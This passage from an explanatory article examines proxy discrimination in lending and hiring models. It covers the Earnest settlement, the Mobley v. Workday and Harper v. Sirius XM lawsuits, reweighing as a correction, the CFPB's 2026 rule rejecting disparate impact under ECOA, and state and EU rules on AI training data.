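Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused non-citizens without a green card before assessing whether they could repay. A lender with such a rule can't use its own data to find out whether the rule makes sense, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused (the selective labels problem).

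Applicants were unlikely to discover any of this. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff picked them from a drop-down menu. The office alleged that some versions of the menu left out educational variables, so staff chose another reason.

Earnest denied the allegations. The agreement gives no figures for the difference between groups and no evidence on whether a college's default rate helped predict whether an individual would default, so it is more useful for understanding how a proxy can get into a model than for measuring the harm.

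Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models. The settlement does not ban degree type, which the models had also used. Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year and record each applicant's inputs, score, decision and any later default. Those records would let it check whether an input predicts default within a group, if it knew which applicants belonged to that group. The settlement does not specify how to find out, so Earnest may have to guess race from names and addresses, which introduces the distortions that Xin and colleagues measured.

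### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), whose article *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* relays reporting by Reuters. The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

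A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say people made more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and received more than 27 million job offers, or about 8 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, fewer than 1 in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But at the company Li and colleagues studied, only about 1 application in 200 led to a hire. At that rate, 61% of people who applied 100 times would never be hired.

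In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin wrote that a disparate impact claim requires the plaintiffs to show a significant impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue and show that the practice caused the impact. The plaintiffs therefore need data on many applicants.

#### The three features

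The first feature at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them and reports the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired both in 2024 when it bought HiredScore, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

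The plaintiffs allege, and Workday disputes, that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. A model trained that way would have no examples of good workers whom those employers had turned away. An earlier version of the complaint made a similar allegation about a fourth tool, the Assessment Connector. It also alleged that the tool recommends fewer members of a protected group once the data show that an employer disfavours them. Workday's lawyers replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features.

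If Candidate Skills Match only compares skills, it can't copy employers' past decisions. It could still favour one group's way of describing the same skill, as Amazon's model did with verbs such as "executed", but no public evidence so far shows whether it does.

#### What the judge has ruled

Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. She reasoned that, on the facts alleged, the software takes part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

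In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. In July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even from people living outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also relied on a state precedent under which a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

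The other claim came from Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", a phrase that Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. If she is right, these patterns act as a proxy for poor health, as a career gap can, and deleting a diagnosis from the application would not remove them. Lin let the claim proceed. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it.

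These rulings determine what the plaintiffs may try to prove. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true. Workday calls the claims false and told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", but that reply doesn't address proxies.

#### Who has the data

Workday tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the test data. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, because Workday has no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records.

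Workday did have to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools. The reports may help show what Workday knew about differences between groups, but they are poor evidence of how the software treats applicants at thousands of other employers. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have their lawyers direct bias tests so that the results stay privileged. A company that does this may correct its model sooner, because it has less to fear from testing, but outsiders will not learn what was wrong with the model.

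#### The fight over group claims

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes as well. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes both filings.

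Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000. Each customer chooses which features to switch on, and the three features come from two companies that trained them on different data. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. If that is right, the plaintiffs have not shown a difference by age nearly four years into the case.

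Workday also points out that, in the plaintiffs' own declarations, they got the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This suggests that the software can't explain all the rejections. But people who join a lawsuit because almost every employer rejected them will report rejections from both kinds of employer, even if the software lowers older applicants' chances. A fair comparison needs all the applicants at both kinds of employer, including those who got interviews.

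Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, its 15,000 members will have to sue individually, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Each would need much the same evidence about thousands of other applicants, and few could afford to gather it.

### Harper v. Sirius XM

Arshon Harper sued the radio company Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, without a lawyer. According to the National Law Review, he says the company rejected him for all but one of the roughly 150 jobs he applied for. Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* describes his allegation that the hiring software, made by iCIMS, scored applicants on details that act as proxies for race, such as their schools, work history and home postal codes.

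These are all allegations. The inputs he names can carry information about race, but the software may not have given them any weight. Someone with access to it could test this by resubmitting Harper's application with only the postal code changed. Even if the score differed, the court would still need to know how applicants from different areas fared overall.

### Group data that lenders lack

Earnest and the lender in the savings example would probably have trouble correcting their models, because most debiasing methods need data on group membership, such as race. US lenders generally may not collect this data outside mortgages, except to voluntarily test their own compliance, and few have race on file for all their past customers.

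Small-business loans will become another exception. A 2010 law requires lenders to record the race, sex and ethnicity of the owners of small businesses that apply for credit. The CFPB's deadline for complying with its rule on this requirement is January 1, 2028.

A lender can sometimes correct a model without these data. In the example with wrong labels, reweighing by true group gave high savers nearly the same score in both areas, 13.1% in the North and 14.0% in the South. A lender that doesn't know the groups can instead reweigh by postal area, so that both areas have the same default rate in the training data. The scores are then 11.4% and 12.6%. With a cutoff of 15%, the lender accepts all high savers either way.

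Reweighing by area works here because area predicts group membership fairly well and has no effect of its own on default. If the factory in the South were closing, reweighing would also erase part of a real difference in risk. The lender would need to know why the areas differ before it could safely choose this correction.

The law may bar a lender from using data it has. Setting separate cutoffs by race is disparate treatment, because the lender is deciding on the basis of race. Reweighing uses race only in training, so two new applicants with the same inputs get the same score whatever their race. This is easier to defend, but a court could still object that the lender chose the weights because of race. Replacing a college's default rate with the applicant's own payment record carries much less legal risk, because the lender can justify the change by accuracy alone.

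### The 2026 rule on credit discrimination

Until July 2026, a lender had a legal reason to take some of these risks, because the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) had recognised disparate impact claims since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, removed that provision and declared that the Act doesn't allow such claims.

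The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other listed characteristics. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. The CFPB says the employment and housing laws contain such language but ECOA doesn't. The old regulation was based on what congressional committees had written about ECOA, which the CFPB thinks can't outweigh the text.

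It also raised two practical concerns. Lenders that fear liability might take race into account when they design their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent. They might also avoid cheaper or newer methods because they can't predict the effects on each group.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents argued that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws with similar wording, and that Congress's purpose and fifty years of regulation support the same reading here. The history favours them. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court's leading disparate impact case, as a guide. Opponents also said that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt AI, because a model can harm a group without anyone intending it.

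The CFPB's concern about race in policy-making applies to debiasing. A lender that searches a thousand models for the one with the smallest racial gap is taking race into account, as the CFPB says. But lenders have to measure the gap to discover that an input such as a college's default rate is causing it. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may still estimate customers' race to check their own compliance.

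#### Proxies under the new rule

Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* reports that the rule leaves an exception for neutral criteria that "function as proxies" for protected characteristics. Supporters of the rule said the remaining protection covers a lender that intentionally uses a proxy to discriminate.

If intent is necessary, most of the proxies described so far fall outside the Act. A bank that picks a postal code because most of its residents are Black breaks the law, but the lender in the savings example does not, because it uses the area only to predict default. The outcome is less clear if an auditor shows the lender that the area's effect disappears once savings are known, and the lender keeps using the area anyway. Keeping the input would suggest that the lender is indifferent to B, but not that it wants to exclude B.

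#### The position in December 2026

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many lenders that are not banks, ended its disparate impact enforcement in August 2026. Opponents have gone to court, including in Washington, D.C., where a pending case seeks to have the rule thrown out, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Fourteen state attorneys general maintain that disparate impact claims survive.

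The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims. In 2024 it held that courts, not agencies, ultimately decide what a statute means, so a judge could read the Act differently from the CFPB. For now, lenders face less risk from federal regulators, but they can't be sure that a court would reject a claim.

The Federal Reserve, and not the CFPB, writes the Act's rules for most car dealers, so the change doesn't automatically apply to them.

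The Earnest case shows why state law still matters. The attorney general alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and, separately, was an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer protection law. The CFPB's rule weakens the first claim but doesn't change the state law behind the second.

### Housing and employment law

The rule does not amend the laws on housing or employment, under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims.

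| Decision | Main federal law | Disparate impact claims | Race data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act and ECOA | allowed under the Fair Housing Act | lenders must record it |
| Student loan or credit card | ECOA | rejected by the CFPB, undecided by the Supreme Court | lenders generally may not ask |
| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | allowed | large employers report on their workforce |
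| Hiring, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | allowed, though courts disagree about job applicants | not relevant |

Mortgage lenders have the data to find a disparity and a legal reason to look for one. Student loan and credit card lenders mostly lack the data, and their federal legal reason to look is now in doubt. The evidence about American lending already comes largely from mortgages, and their share of it may grow as a result.

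An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order affects which cases federal agencies bring, but it doesn't repeal Title VII or the age discrimination law, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that finds a fault in its screening model therefore runs less legal risk by repairing it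 before anyone applies than by changing the results afterwards.

### State rules on hiring software

California's regulations on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, a much broader test than intent. An employer may have to justify a correlated input if it disadvantages a group, but the correlation alone doesn't make the input illegal. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. Those records could help with the problem in the Workday case, where neither side has produced the data needed to compare applicants by age.

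A Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. Employers there can't escape a claim by arguing that the software made the choice, so they have a reason to question their vendors about training data and proxies. The law doesn't give them access to the model, though.

Colorado has had more difficulty with a broader law. The law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI, including hiring and lending models, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026.

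### The European Union's rules on training data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates training data directly. It treats models as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Developers of these models must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

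These duties closely match some of the faults in training data. A developer that follows them would add records from an underrepresented group and check whether staff had misrecorded repaid loans. Selective labels are harder to deal with. When the lender in the savings example knows everyone's savings, its data could pass all these checks, but it still refuses 20% of A and 60% of B. It refused 80% of B when it knew only each applicant's area.

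The Act also addresses the shortage of group data by letting developers of high-risk models process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. European privacy law generally restricts the use of such data. Developers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

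A European developer could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to test whether postal code predicts default within each group, or to reweight past borrowers. An American credit card company would usually have to guess applicants' ethnicity. Even with permission to use this data, a European developer may find it incomplete, because applicants may refuse to state their ethnicity and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The permission also doesn't allow a lender to set a different cutoff for each ethnic group.

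The Act originally scheduled these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed allowing the use of sensitive data to correct bias in other AI systems as well.
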